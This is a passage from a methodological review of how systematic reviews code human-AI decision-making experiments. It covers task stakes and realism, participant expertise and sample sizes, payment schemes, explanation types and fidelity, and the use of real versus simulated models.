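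The same preference appears in the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in April 2026. Participants nearly always chose between two or more fixed options, and they gave a numerical value in only one study. The reviewers point out that text from a generative AI often has no single correct version, and that measures for such cases are still "highly underexplored".

Artificial tasks don't fit the last characteristic well. For example, when researchers decide which medicine cures an alien, the correct answers come neither from human judges nor from nature. A coder would need a third category for these tasks.

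### How common toy tasks are

Most studies in the field do not use toy tasks, if a toy task is an invented one. Lai and colleagues conclude that most studies focus on high-stakes domains (justice, medicine, finance and education), while some still use artificial and generic tasks. The papers they cite support the second part of this conclusion, with only 9 of the 73 (12%) using an artificial task, or 15 (21%) counting generic tasks.

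The first half of the claim is less certain. Only 34 of the 73 papers (47%) have a task in one of those four domains, and some of these tasks, such as predicting which marketing email will do better, have low stakes. Serious domains are very common, but "most" is probably too strong.

*A Missing Piece in the Puzzle* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2023) covers 127 articles from human-computer interaction (HCI) conferences and journals, published between January 2019 and August 2022. The reviewers judged the stakes of each task separately. They classified 39.7% of tasks as high-stakes and 54.8% as low-stakes, while 5.4% had both high-stakes and low-stakes versions. Tasks with a high-stakes version therefore made up 45% of the total, close to the 47% above.

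Salimzadeh and colleagues had to infer many of these codes because 67.7% of the studies did not say how risky the task was. Among those that did, high-stakes studies were about twice as common as low-stakes ones (18.3% against 8.6% of the whole corpus). The reviewers judged about two thirds of the studies that did not state the risk to be low-stakes, which suggests that researchers mention the stakes mainly when they are high.

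Reviews have coded the task of estimating a meal's nutritional value in different ways. Lai and colleagues put it under "others", while Raees and Papangelis put it under education. Salimzadeh and colleagues list it among high-stakes domains in a table, but in their text they describe the same kind of task, from an experiment also in the table, as low-risk. How a coder rates the stakes depends on who they imagine making the decision, because someone with diabetes may risk much more than someone who estimates meals for fun.

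The complaint about toy tasks is stronger if it also covers serious decisions studied outside their real setting. In a typical recidivism experiment, a crowd worker reads a few facts about a defendant and makes a prediction. There is no hearing, nobody can ask a question, and the prediction doesn't affect the defendant, so the participant's decision is low-stakes even though the real one is high-stakes. Lai and colleagues call the focus on high-stakes domains "worrisome" if the participants, consequences and context don't match reality. Such a study may even mislead readers more than one about aliens, because readers are unlikely to mistake a study about aliens for evidence about hospitals.

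Reviewers could avoid this confusion by recording the stakes of the real decision separately from the consequences for participants. Some researchers do create consequences for participants. Salimzadeh and colleagues describe an experiment by Guttman et al. in which participants approved or rejected requests to run software on company computers. In the high-stakes version, a malicious hacker was targeting them, while in the low-stakes version they could win an invitation to a party. Other researchers pay participants for correct decisions and deduct a larger amount for wrong ones. This gives participants something to lose, but the consequences are much less serious than those of a decision to send someone to jail.

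### Domains in the newer reviews

The reviews of 2024 to 2026 don't agree on a leading domain. The table includes the 2021 survey for comparison, without its "others" group.

| Review | Period searched | Papers | Most common domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, 2021 | 2018–2021 | 73 cited for their tasks | Finance and business (15), leisure (13), law and civic life (12) |
| Kim and colleagues, 2024 | After 2000, to November 2023 | 73 | Healthcare (16) |
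| Mangold and colleagues, 2025 | 2016–2023 | 65 | Consumer and lifestyle (9), healthcare (8), entertainment and creativity (8) |
| Raees and Papangelis, 2026 | 2018–2025 | 22 | Education (7), business and work (7), leisure, sports and arts (5) |

Healthcare accounts for 11% of the papers in the 2021 survey, half its share in the 2024 review, but differences in sources and inclusion rules could again explain much of the gap. The categories also differ. Mangold and colleagues count film recommendations as consumer and lifestyle and most games as entertainment, whereas Lai and colleagues put both under leisure. So we can't tell from the table whether researchers have moved from one domain to another.

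Even within one review, the groups can overlap. Raees and Papangelis list two of the studies they reviewed under both drug prescription, a critical domain, and logic puzzles, a leisure task. Adding up the studies in each domain would count these two twice.

The newer reviews do support the claim that no domain dominates. The three largest domain groups in Mangold and colleagues' review contain only 25 of the 65 papers. A finding that holds "across XAI user studies" is therefore an average over fitness apps, diagnoses, games and much else.

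### How datasets steer the choice

Of the 12 papers on law and civic life in the 2021 survey, 11 are about reoffending or bail. Lai and colleagues attribute the popularity of this topic to datasets such as COMPAS, a collection of records on American defendants that became well known through an investigation by the news organization ProPublica. They found little research on AI in hiring, despite much public debate about it, and attribute this to a lack of available data.

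A dataset also shapes the question that participants answer. A dataset about defendants, for example, might record each person's age, number of earlier offences and whether they were later arrested. Researchers train a model to predict arrest from the other facts, then ask participants to make the same prediction. But a judge has to decide whether to release someone and on what conditions, which is a different question from whether the police will arrest that person again.

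The income task is further from any real decision. Participants predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year because the Adult Income dataset divides people at that amount, a threshold that Lai and colleagues call outdated and somewhat arbitrary. The data describe real people, but it is hard to think of a job that includes this prediction. A coder who records "finance, high stakes" would not capture how far the task is from a real decision.

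Salimzadeh and colleagues examined the reasons researchers gave for choosing their tasks and found little depth. One team chose a task because its domain had many datasets, and another because earlier studies had used it. The facts shown to participants also tend to come straight from the dataset, even when some are irrelevant or misleading.

Reusing a dataset does make it easier for two teams with the same task to compare results, but less than one might expect, because teams often present the same records very differently, as measures of complexity show. Lai and colleagues would prefer researchers to find out which decisions people need help with and then build datasets for those decisions.

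The newest corpus suggests less dependence on COMPAS. Only one of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis uses it, whereas 15% of the papers in the 2021 survey deal with reoffending or bail. But the newer corpus is small and covers a much narrower topic, so the drop could easily be due to chance or selection. Several of its other studies use standard data on income or loans, so convenience may still explain many choices.

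### Counting information and steps

Salimzadeh and colleagues wanted a scale on which reviewers could compare tasks from different domains. They adapted a framework by Robert Wood, who defined complexity by the task itself, regardless of the ability of the person doing it. It has three parts:

- Component complexity is the number of distinct pieces of information that the person has to process.
- Coordinative complexity is the number of steps.
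- Dynamic complexity is the amount by which the information or the steps can change during the task.

In the worked example, participants see the AI's prediction and seven facts about a defendant, which gives a component complexity of 8. They make a first decision, look at the prediction and make a final decision, which is three steps. Nothing changes during the task, so the dynamic complexity is 0.

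Explanations also count as information. Suppose each of the 40 applications in the invented loan study lists eight facts. The AI's recommendation is the ninth piece of information, and the explanation, a line with the main reasons, is the tenth. When Salimzadeh and colleagues code whole experiments, they normally count each case as one step, so the three scores are (10, 40, 0). They call a component complexity (the first score) of 5 to 9 medium and anything above 9 high, based on the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold five to nine items in short-term memory. Adding the explanation would therefore move the loan task from medium to high.

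This matters for coding because the groups in an experiment can have different scores. Salimzadeh and colleagues record only the score of the group that tests the researchers' main idea, which is usually the most complex group. In the loan study, they would record the score of the group with explanations but not that of the comparison group.

Under the scheme, 33.7% of the tasks in the 127 articles had low component complexity, 40% had medium and 26.2% had high. The tasks averaged 6.9 pieces of information, with a standard deviation of 4.3. These two figures must exclude the outliers, which made up 12% of tasks and had scores from 24 to 132, because including them would make the standard deviation larger than 4.3.

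The average task took about 25 steps, though one experiment reached 420 by asking participants 210 questions about quality control in a fictional glass factory. Changes during the task were rare, and usually occurred because participants could choose whether and when to see the AI's recommendation.

More than 93% of the tasks with low component complexity were low-stakes and required no special knowledge. Highly complex tasks tended to be high-stakes and to resemble real problems, except for some recommender-system tasks that showed many user preferences. Salimzadeh and colleagues conclude that findings can carry over between studies with simple tasks because these tasks are so alike. That may be true, but the similarity among simple tasks is no reason to expect the same findings in a hospital.

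Tasks that share a label can also score very differently. Five recidivism tasks in their examples range from 8 to 132 pieces of information and from 10 to 200 steps. The task with 132 pieces combined recidivism with loan risk and showed many of the variables in scatter plots.

The scores have obvious weaknesses as measures of difficulty. The number of steps mostly reflects the length of the experiment. A study of an AI for eye disease in working clinics has a coordinative complexity of 1, the same as an experiment in which participants imagined that Facebook had suspended their account. The count of information treats a simple table and a sophisticated plot alike. One of the lowest scores in the corpus is for judging from a video whether someone's attention has drifted, a task many people would find hard.

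Additive explanations, a common kind, give each fact a contribution to the AI's output. Salimzadeh and colleagues assume that participants may then consider every combination of facts. For n facts, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, including single facts, so they set the dynamic complexity at 2ⁿ − 1 − n. With seven facts, this is 120, and it seems unlikely that any participant thinks about that many combinations.

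There is also little evidence that the scores predict how well people do. The reviewers cite only three studies that accounted for complexity in their design. Bansal et al. found that people and AI together performed worse as the number of visible facts increased. Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al. found that participants had more trouble detecting the AI's errors when they saw more facts. Tolmeijer et al. found no effect on performance. Raees and Papangelis repeat in 2026 that researchers often ignore task difficulty, but they cite Salimzadeh and colleagues for this, so it isn't an independent count.

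A simpler approach is to code difficulty relative to human ability. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2023), another systematic review, labels a task of pumping up balloons as requiring no expertise and a task of classifying shapes as "superhuman". Both are artificial tasks with simulated AI, so recording only the domain would miss this difference. The labels are cruder than the three scores but probably closer to what a reader wants to know, so a careful reviewer could record both.

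### Realistic decisions

In their CHI 2026 review, Raees and colleagues argue that HCI research "largely overlooks" the need to replicate realistic decision-making scenarios. Realism is partly a matter of judgement. According to a third-party summary of the paper, they acknowledge that theirs is only one possible way to categorize the literature.

In a related review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis found that the task was not relevant to the participants' expertise in 45% of them. About half of the papers acknowledge the limits of using lay people and tasks that have little to do with their knowledge or stakes, so many researchers evidently know about the problem and accept it for practical reasons.

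Proxy tasks also depart from real decisions. Salimzadeh and colleagues give the share of proxy tasks as 14% in the results and 25% in the discussion, without explaining the difference. By either figure, proxy tasks were a minority in this corpus.

They also criticize many experiments for including too many cases. Few people make a hundred decisions of the same kind in one sitting, and tired participants may stop reading the explanations. Salimzadeh and colleagues recommend spreading the cases over several sessions, which would also show how behaviour develops over time. Long sessions are realistic for some work, though, such as content moderation, where people go through long queues of similar cases.

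Some tasks are unrealistic because they involve a person at all. In the 2023 review, around half of the tasks with medium component complexity were either artificial or did not necessarily need human intervention, such as deciding whether a review is positive. Lai and colleagues have a similar concern about emulation tasks. When people already do well on their own, advice can do little more than catch lapses of attention, and it is unclear whether the results apply to discovery tasks.

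Reviewers who want to code realism would need to record the working conditions as well as the case material. According to *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025), a paper on AI systems that support clinical decisions, these systems are meant to save clinicians time and effort as well as improve accuracy, but many designs fall short of these aims outside the laboratory. An experiment with real doctors and real patient files can miss these failures if the doctors have no other patients waiting.

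### What artificial tasks are good for

Lai and colleagues give two arguments for artificial tasks: lay people can do them, and researchers can control for confounding factors, such as what participants already know.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people make more mistakes when an explanation is a long rule instead of a short one. If the task is about real medicines, a participant who happens to be a nurse may ignore the rule and answer from memory. Random assignment would spread the nurses evenly between the two groups on average, so they wouldn't bias the comparison. But they would make the difference between the groups smaller, because the length of a rule doesn't affect someone who ignores it. If the task is about alien medicines instead, nobody has experience with them, so everyone has to use the rule. The researcher also knows every correct answer and can decide when the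 AI will be wrong.

Limited access to experts is also a reasonable argument for using a fictional task such as alien medicine. When crowd workers take the place of doctors in a real medical task, doctors might behave differently. Alien medicine has no experts, so a lay participant who has read the instructions is as qualified as anyone.

These arguments defend claims about how people use an explanation when they have no other knowledge to draw on. They also defend counterexamples, since a well-run experiment about fictional aliens is enough to refute the claim that explanations always help people notice an AI's mistakes.

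Claims about how much an explanation would help doctors are still open to doubt when they rest on an artificial task. Doctors may catch the AI's errors by comparing its advice with what they know about the disease, but the artificial task deliberately removes that knowledge. Claims about trust are also open to doubt if Jacovi et al. are right that trust requires having something to lose.

The defence is weaker for the recidivism experiments with crowd workers. Participants may have strong opinions about crime, so the researcher loses much of the control that a task about aliens would offer. They also don't face a judge's responsibilities, so the task loses much of its realism. The experiments still use real data, with its irregular patterns and the model errors that come with it. This makes them useful for testing whether people can spot a real model's mistakes, but the label "high-stakes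 decision-making" greatly overstates what they test.

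## Recording the participants: lay people, experts and sample sizes

Reviewers need to code participants' expertise in the domain separately from their expertise in AI. In a study where people predict whether a defendant will reoffend, for example, a judge may know little about risk models, a data scientist may know little about courts, and a crowd worker may know little about either. Reviewers also need to record how many people took part, how the researchers divided them among the conditions and how much each participant was paid.

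### Two kinds of expertise

Suppose the explanation in the loan study reads "debt compared with income: +0.3". A loan officer can tell whether the applicant's debt is a concern, but may misread 0.3 as a 30% risk of default. A data scientist will probably recognize 0.3 as the amount this factor added to the model's score, but may not know that an experienced lender would ignore this kind of debt.

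| | Knows lending | Doesn't know lending |
|---|---|---|
| Knows AI | Analyst who builds the bank's credit models | Data scientist from another industry |
| Doesn't know AI | Loan officer | Typical lay participant |

If a reviewer codes the data scientists in a lending study only as "experts", readers may conclude that loan officers can use the explanation. If the reviewer records only that the participants had no lending experience, this groups them with crowd workers, and readers may conclude that anyone can understand the explanation. Neither conclusion is justified, even if the original paper states clearly who took part.

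In 2021, Lai and colleagues noted that many researchers distinguish only "domain experts" from "lay users", and argued that AI literacy matters too. They pointed to a framework by Suresh et al. that also divides knowledge within each field into formal, instrumental and personal knowledge, which are roughly what someone has studied, what they can operate and what they have experienced. For example, doctors who use an AI tool draw on all three kinds of medical knowledge, and their familiarity with machine-learning tools also matters. Someone coding studies for a review may not need all these categories, but formal training and practical experience are worth recording separately, since a medical student has some of the first and very little of the second.

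The newer reviews follow this advice only in part. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (July 2025) counts AI knowledge and domain knowledge separately, but defines an expert as someone with sufficient knowledge of AI "or related domains". Raees and Papangelis (April 2026) have a single category for "Domain/AI Users". This does little harm in their review because the category contains only two studies, but in a larger corpus it would group radiologists with software engineers.

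Participants' expertise can change the result of an experiment. Rong and colleagues describe one by Paleja et al. in which explanations improved novices' performance but worsened that of experts. In another, by Feng and Boyd-Graber, experts benefited from examples, and novices from explanations based on features of the input. These are only two experiments, but they suggest that an explanation that helps lay people may not help professionals.

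Researchers who directly compare experts and novices can't randomly assign people to be experts. Anik and Bunt, for example, grouped their participants as experts, intermediates or beginners in machine learning. If the experts in such a study are also younger or better educated, the researchers can't easily tell whether expertise, age or education explains the result.

Researchers also tend to measure expertise by asking people to rate themselves, according to Raees and Papangelis. A short test would be more convincing. In the loan study, the researcher could ask participants before the first application what "+0.3" means. A reviewer could then code AI knowledge from the answers instead of from a job title.

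### How often the participants match the task

Lai and colleagues conclude, without giving a count, that experts are "seldom" the participants, although many of the tasks require expertise. They attribute the use of crowd workers to practical reasons and consider it unclear whether the results would apply to judges or doctors.

In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed (91%), the participants were lay people or crowd workers. The reviewers considered the task irrelevant to the participants' expertise in only 45% of the studies, or about 10, so at least about 10 studies with lay participants did not have this problem. Treating every lay sample as a flaw would roughly double the number of mismatches. Lay people can reasonably plan a trip or judge a film review, two of the tasks in this corpus, and an AI for such tasks would have lay users.

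Experts are much less rare in the 2025 corpus of *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, where 35 of the 121 studies (29%) had domain experts as participants and another 18 had people with various levels of domain knowledge, probably including some experts. The reviewers searched a wider range of sources than Lai and colleagues and included interview studies, for which a handful of professionals can be enough. In the healthcare review, people with medical training would have been in the majority even if unsuitable participants had not been excluded. So the claim that researchers seldom study experts seems right for experiments on decisions with AI advice, but too strong for XAI user studies in general.

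A mismatch between participants and intended users may bias the results in a particular direction. Raees and Papangelis cite research in which people without expertise relied more heavily on AI advice, especially in complex tasks. An experiment in which crowd workers diagnose patients might therefore overstate how readily doctors follow the AI. But the reviewers also list domain knowledge among the factors that reduce appropriate reliance, based on one study of bird identification. Experts may follow the AI less often and still misjudge when to ignore it.

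### Between-subjects and within-subjects designs

In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one condition. In the loan study, half the participants see explanations and the other half don't. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees every condition, for example 40 applications with explanations and 40 without. A mixed design combines the two. Dominguez et al., for instance, gave explanations to only some participants, and those participants saw several types.

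Rong and colleagues report that slightly more than 55% of the user studies in their 2022 review were between-subjects, around 30% within-subjects and about 15% mixed. Their table puts the between-subjects share lower, at about half of the entries. It lists 45 different papers as between-subjects, 30 as within-subjects and 16 as mixed, with a few papers under more than one heading.

The main advantage of a within-subjects design is that it needs fewer people. Some participants are better at judging loans than others, and in a between-subjects study these differences make the effect of the explanation hard to see. A within-subjects study compares each person with themselves, so much of this variation cancels out.

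Take the earlier example, in which explanations raise the average score from 28 to 30 out of 40, with a standard deviation of 4. If people's scores with and without explanations have a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores is

4 × √(2 × (1 − r)).

With r = 0.8, this is about 2.5. The table shows how precisely a researcher could estimate the improvement of 2 in studies of different sizes. The last column gives the margin of a 95% confidence interval, assuming the sample has exactly these standard deviations.

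| Participants | Design | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 309 | Two groups | ±0.9 |
| 30 | Two groups | ±3.0 |
| 14 | Two groups | ±4.7 |
| 14 | Everyone in both conditions | ±1.5 |
| 5 | Everyone in both conditions | ±3.1 |

Fourteen people who go through both conditions can be enough to detect an improvement of 2, whereas 30 people in two groups usually are not. But this depends on how consistent each person's scores are across the two conditions. If the correlation between those scores is only 0.3, the margin of error for the 14 people grows to ±2.7, too wide to distinguish that improvement from none.

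Another drawback of within-subjects designs is that learning can carry over between conditions. Someone who has just seen 40 explanations may have learned what the AI relies on, and could use it in the next 40 cases, which come without explanations. This would make the explanations look less useful than they are. Researchers can have half of the participants start without explanations, which balances out practice and tiredness but doesn't undo what the other half have learned. Rong and colleagues include order and learning effects in their checklist for researchers.

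The choice of design can also determine whether researchers find an effect. One paper in Rong and colleagues' review examined whether explanations affect how fair people think a system is. The effect was statistically significant in a within-subjects comparison but not in a between-subjects one. The within-subjects test may have been more sensitive, or people may notice a difference in fairness only when they can compare two versions, which users of a real system rarely can. If a review didn't record the design, its readers would see only two contradictory results.

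### Many lay people or a few experts

Researchers who need professionals as participants often use within-subjects designs because they can recruit only a few. Rong and colleagues mention one study with 14 medical professionals and another with five radiologists. They also cite Gegenfurtner et al., who examined 73 sources and found that most included only five or perhaps ten experts.

Studies with lay people can be much larger. The between-subjects studies in the same review usually had at least 30 participants, and one had 1,250 in five conditions. Within-subjects studies had up to 740 participants when no special knowledge was needed. But some groups of lay people are hard to find on crowdsourcing platforms. Ooge et al. studied school students, with 12 in each condition.

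The newer reviews give very different average sample sizes. The 121 studies in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) had a mean of 95 participants, with a standard deviation of 126. Raees and Papangelis report a mean of 309 and a standard deviation of 274. The reviews cover different kinds of studies, so the gap doesn't show that samples have tripled. Raees and Papangelis included only studies with quantitative measures of reliance, most of them with crowd workers. In the 2025 review, 20 studies were purely qualitative, mainly interviews, and another 36 combined qualitative and quantitative methods. Interview studies can be informative with few participants. For example, interviews with 12 doctors may reveal a lot about what they expect from an explanation.

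The averages are also a poor guide to the size of a typical study. In the 2025 corpus, samples ranged from 3 to 680 people, and 81 of the 121 studies (67%) had fewer than 100. A few large studies must be raising the average, so a median would be more informative.

Readers can't tell from the total number of participants whether a sample was large enough. If a researcher divides 309 people among six conditions, each has only about 51. A study with two models, three types of explanation and two kinds of data already has 12 conditions. Reviewers should therefore record the number of people per condition, counting only those left after exclusions, since studies can exclude many of the people they recruit.

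More participants make an estimate more precise, but they don't make it apply to other groups. Suppose explanations improve lay people's scores by 2 points but don't help loan officers. A study with 309 lay people will probably show an improvement between 1 and 3 points, and a study with 3,000 will come closer to 2. Neither will show that loan officers gain nothing. A study with 14 loan officers would measure the effect on them directly, but its estimate could easily be off by a point or more, and it would count for little in a meta-analysis.

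The best sample depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A large lay sample seems better for claims about how people in general read a certain kind of chart. But 14 doctors probably provide better evidence about clinical practice than 300 crowd workers, provided that the researchers report how uncertain their estimate is.

### How researchers pay crowd workers

Most crowd workers take part mainly for the money, so the payment scheme can affect how they treat the AI's advice. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) examined these schemes in 97 papers on human-AI decision-making published up to November 2023. They began with the 81 papers on Lai and colleagues' public list, so the two corpora overlap.

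Researchers reported a base payment in 83 of the papers, a bonus in 52, and both in 47. (The reviewers also count 41 papers with only a base payment, but 83 − 47 is 36, which fits their other totals.) Most researchers didn't explain how they chose the amounts, but a few referred to the minimum wage or the platform's recommendations.

Bonuses usually depend on performance, most often on accuracy. In one study, participants received $1 for completing the task and another $5 if they were right in more than 65% of cases. Such a bonus may not encourage careful thinking, because participants can earn it by copying every answer from an AI that is right in 75% of cases. With a flat payment, participants earn the most per hour by finishing quickly, which may also mean copying the AI. A reviewer who wants to compare reliance across studies should therefore record both the payment rule and the AI's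 accuracy.

There is little evidence on how much incentives matter in practice. Only 12 of the 97 papers discuss their possible impact. In one experiment, rewards affected how much people over-relied on the AI, while in another the amount at stake had no effect on lay people's trust in a model. The tasks and outcomes were different, so the results don't necessarily conflict. A bonus is unlikely to motivate people who don't understand it, but Kaur and colleagues also found only five papers that discuss how the researchers told participants about the payment.

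### Missing details and countries

Reviewers can code expertise only if the original papers describe it. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, about half of the studies or fewer reported each of these details:

| Detail | Studies that report it | Share of 121 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 60 | 50% |
| Domain knowledge | 57 | 47% |
| Gender | 56 | 46% |
| AI knowledge | 34 | 28% |

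Studies report participants' AI knowledge least often, although it probably matters more than age or gender for whether someone understands an explanation. The reviewers' breakdown by level of AI knowledge is unreliable because its figures don't add up to the total. If the only error is in the number of studies with AI experts, that number should be 6 instead of 27. AI experts could therefore be the largest group in the breakdown or only half as common as novices. The figures for domain knowledge are closer, with 55 studies in the breakdown and 57 in the total.

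Missing details aren't spread evenly across the studies. The reviewers found only two studies whose participants had no domain knowledge, even though 22 of the experiments used crowdsourcing platforms. Researchers who recruit radiologists will almost certainly report their expertise, while those who hire crowd workers may see no reason to mention that they lack it. Many of the studies that don't report domain knowledge therefore probably had lay participants. Experts took part in 35 of the 57 studies that do report it (61%), but that share is almost certainly too high for the whole corpus.

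Reviewers should also record the participants' country. An explanation such as "short credit history" may puzzle people who live where lenders don't use credit histories. The 2025 reviewers recorded where the studies' authors work, and their participant details include age, gender, education, race, income and occupation, but not country. The authors' location is a poor substitute because a team in Germany can hire participants in Britain or India through an online platform.

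Rong and colleagues advise researchers to recruit people who resemble the real users of the application. Some of the researchers whose studies they reviewed took particular care to match the average population. Matching supports claims about that population, but even a representative American sample can't show how people in Japan would respond. Reviewers could code the sample's country separately from the population named in the paper's conclusion to show how often researchers generalize beyond the population they sampled. If a paper doesn't name the sample's country, "not reported" is a safer code than a guess from the authors' addresses.

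## Recording the explanation and the accuracy of the AI

Two studies of loan decisions can have the same task and the same kind of participants but differ in the explanation they use and the accuracy of the AI's advice. One might show a bar chart of the main factors with advice that is nearly always right, while the other might show three similar past applicants with advice that is wrong in four cases out of ten. If a reviewer records both studies only as "explanation against no explanation", readers can't tell why the results differ. Reviewers therefore code the type of explanation, the system behind it and, much less often, how accurate the AI was.

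### Types of explanation

The examples below all explain why the AI in the loan study recommends rejecting an applicant.

| Type | What participants see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | The parts of the input that influenced the output, often with weights | "Missed payments: strong influence. Income: moderate influence." |
| Example-based | Similar cases with known outcomes | "These three past applicants had similar files, and none of them repaid." |
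| Counterfactual | A change that would lead to a different output | "With no missed payments, the recommendation would be approval." |
| Concept-based | A higher-level idea that the model detected in the input | "This file matches the concept 'unstable employment'." |
| Rule-based | An if-then rule that the case satisfies | "If an applicant missed two payments and earns under $30,000, recommend rejection." |
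| Natural-language | A rationale in ordinary sentences | "She struggled to repay smaller loans, so a larger one would be risky." |

These categories overlap. A counterfactual explanation can name a feature, as in the table, or show an invented applicant who differs only in having missed no payments. "Natural-language" describes the form of an explanation, whose content could belong to any of the other types. For example, Lai and colleagues describe a COVID-19 chatbot by Tsai et al. that gives reasons such as "you are feeling ill". They call it feature-based in one passage, but also list the study under example-based and natural-language explanations. Mangold and colleagues partly avoid this problem by coding the content of an explanation separately from its form (graphical, numerical or textual).

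The reviews also disagree on whether a confidence score ("the AI is 85% sure") is an explanation. Lai and colleagues list it separately, as information about the model's uncertainty. Mangold and colleagues give confidence scores as an example of a numerical explanation, and Rong and colleagues include them in their table on the effects of explanations. A study comparing advice alone with advice plus a confidence score would therefore count as a test of an explanation under two of the reviews but not the third.

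Reviewers usually also record the scope of an explanation. A local explanation is about one output ("missed payments counted most in this application"), while a global one is about the model in general ("across all applications, the model relies mainly on missed payments"). Most types of explanation can have either scope. For example, a complete decision tree is global, while one applicant's path through it is local.

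In 16 of the papers that Lai and colleagues list, participants did not see the AI's prediction, sometimes because the researchers wanted to leave as much of the decision as possible to the person. People can't follow or reject advice they haven't seen, so a reviewer who codes only the explanation could group these studies with others that measure something different.

### Which types are most common

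Feature-based explanations are the most common type in all four reviews that compare types. The table shows the number of papers listed under each type. The figures for Lai and colleagues cover only local explanations, and a paper can appear under several types.

| Type | Lai and colleagues (2018–2021) | Rong and colleagues (five years to 2022) | Raees and Papangelis (2018–2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
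| Feature-based | 30 | About 35 | 11 |
| Example-based | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| Counterfactual | 6 | 4 | No category |
| Concept-based | No category | 8 | No category |
| Rule-based | 7 | Under "other" | No category |
| Natural-language | 4 | No category | No category |

Feature-based explanations are the most common named type in Rong and colleagues' review, but fewer than half of the 97 papers use them. About 40 papers don't fit the standard types and are in a row called "other", which includes rules, strategies for games, recommender systems and new kinds of interface.

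In 2025, Mangold and colleagues also named feature-based explanations as the most prominent approach. In 42 of the 65 papers, people received local explanations, sometimes together with global ones. Textual explanations appeared in 49 papers and graphical ones in 43, so at least 27 papers used both.

Raees and Papangelis cover studies up to 2025, but their coding is less certain. Besides the types in the table, they have a "model-based" category with three studies and a "general" category, for which they mark seven studies but print a total of six. They also cite three studies for the finding that example-based explanations had no effect on appropriate reliance, but in their overview of the corpus they mark two of these as feature-based and not as example-based. Moving both to the example-based category would shrink the lead of feature-based explanations from 11 against 6 to 9 against 8.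 The newest review is therefore weak evidence that feature-based explanations still dominate.

Local explanations may be so common partly because participants in experiments typically see one case, decide, and move on to the next, so an explanation of that case is the obvious thing to give them. A loan officer at a bank might first spend a day learning how the system works, and a global explanation would be more useful for that. Lai and colleagues suspect that the focus on isolated decisions has led researchers to neglect information about the model as a whole.

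### What the label "feature-based" leaves out

Researchers can calculate a feature's influence in different ways. Of the 30 papers with local feature-based explanations in Lai and colleagues' survey, 16 used a model's coefficients, the weights it gives to its inputs. Others analysed a finished model from outside. LIME, used in four papers, approximates the model near one case with a simpler linear model and shows that model's weights. SHAP, used in three, calculates how much each feature changes the output, averaged over all the orders in which one could add the features. Three papers used attention, a component of many neural networks that determines how much weight the model gives each part of the input. In four papers, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves.

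Different explanation methods can give different explanations for the same model and case. Suppose a loan model rejects anyone who has missed payments or a low income, and an applicant has both. One method removes each feature in turn and checks whether the output changes. The model still rejects the applicant each time because the other feature remains, so the method gives both features an importance of 0.

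A calculation like SHAP's starts from an applicant with neither problem and adds the problems one at a time. The first one added changes the output from approval to rejection and gets a contribution of 1, and the second changes nothing and gets 0. Averaging over both orders gives each feature 0.5. One participant would see two irrelevant features and another would see two equally important ones, yet a reviewer would code both explanations as feature-based and local.

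How an explanation is displayed also matters. Rong and colleagues describe an experiment by Schoeffer et al. in which people considered decisions fairer when they saw importance scores for the features. Highlighting the important features without scores had no significant effect. The type of data limits which displays are possible. Highlighted words in a text are easy to read, but coloured areas on a photograph can be noisy, which Lai and colleagues suggest is a reason such maps have been of limited use for explaining image classifications.

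Some displays are interactive. In a study by Cheng et al., also in Lai and colleagues' survey, people understood a university-admissions algorithm better with an interactive explanation than with a static one, but took longer. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* reports that earlier reviews found most explanations to be static. It also describes a way to classify explanations by the question they answer, such as "why", "why not" or "what if". This could be more useful to system designers than the usual types, because users have questions about a decision and rarely care whether the answer comes from LIME or SHAP.

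The third omission is fidelity, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model does. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether differences in fidelity affect people. Their 200 participants looked at charts that each showed a value changing over time. A simulated AI sorted the charts into two classes, and a heatmap marked the stretch of each chart that supposedly determined its class. The researchers had generated both the charts and the AI's answers, so they knew which stretch determined the class and could set the heatmap's overlap with it to exactly 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

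Each participant saw heatmaps of only one fidelity level. They predicted the AI's answer for 20 charts with feedback and then for 20 without it. Without feedback, people were less accurate with 70% or 55% overlap than with 100%, but they did no worse with 55% than with 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Lower fidelity mainly reduced the number of people who predicted the AI's answers well, and even with perfect heatmaps, only some participants scored far above chance.

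A reviewer who recorded only the explanation's type, scope and display would give all four groups the same codes. The results of two heatmap studies could then differ only because one used more faithful heatmaps. It is hard to say how often this happens, because the task was artificial and people who know the subject might notice a misleading heatmap or manage without it.

Reviewers can't copy a fidelity figure from most papers either. Researchers have to estimate fidelity when they use a real model, and Baer and colleagues point out that the two main families of measures can disagree about the same explanation. A reviewer could at least record whether the researchers checked fidelity and which measure they used.

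### Real models and simulated ones

Lai and colleagues list 36 papers that used "shallow" models, such as linear regression and decision trees, 20 that used deep learning models (neural networks with many layers) and 11 that used a simulated AI. Four of the papers used both shallow and deep models. Lai and colleagues suggest that researchers choose shallow models because these are easier to build and explain. Shallow models can also be about as accurate as deep ones when the data has only a few input features, as in many loan datasets.

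Rong and colleagues instead divide models into white-box models, which are simple enough for people to interpret directly, and black-box models, which are too complex or give no access to their internals. Their overview lists about 55 papers as black-box and only 14 as white-box, which seems to contradict the earlier survey. The difference is partly because they searched general AI conferences that Lai and colleagues skipped. The two reviews also classify some models differently. Lai and colleagues count a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, as shallow, while Rong and colleagues count it as a black box. The label "shallow" therefore does not imply that participants, or even the researchers, could follow the model's reasoning.

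In April 2026, Raees and Papangelis counted 15 studies with a real AI and 7 with a simulated one. They name the model for 12 of the studies. Seven of these used regression, support-vector machines (another classical method) or gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The other five used neural networks. Simple models are still common in newer work, at least in this small corpus.

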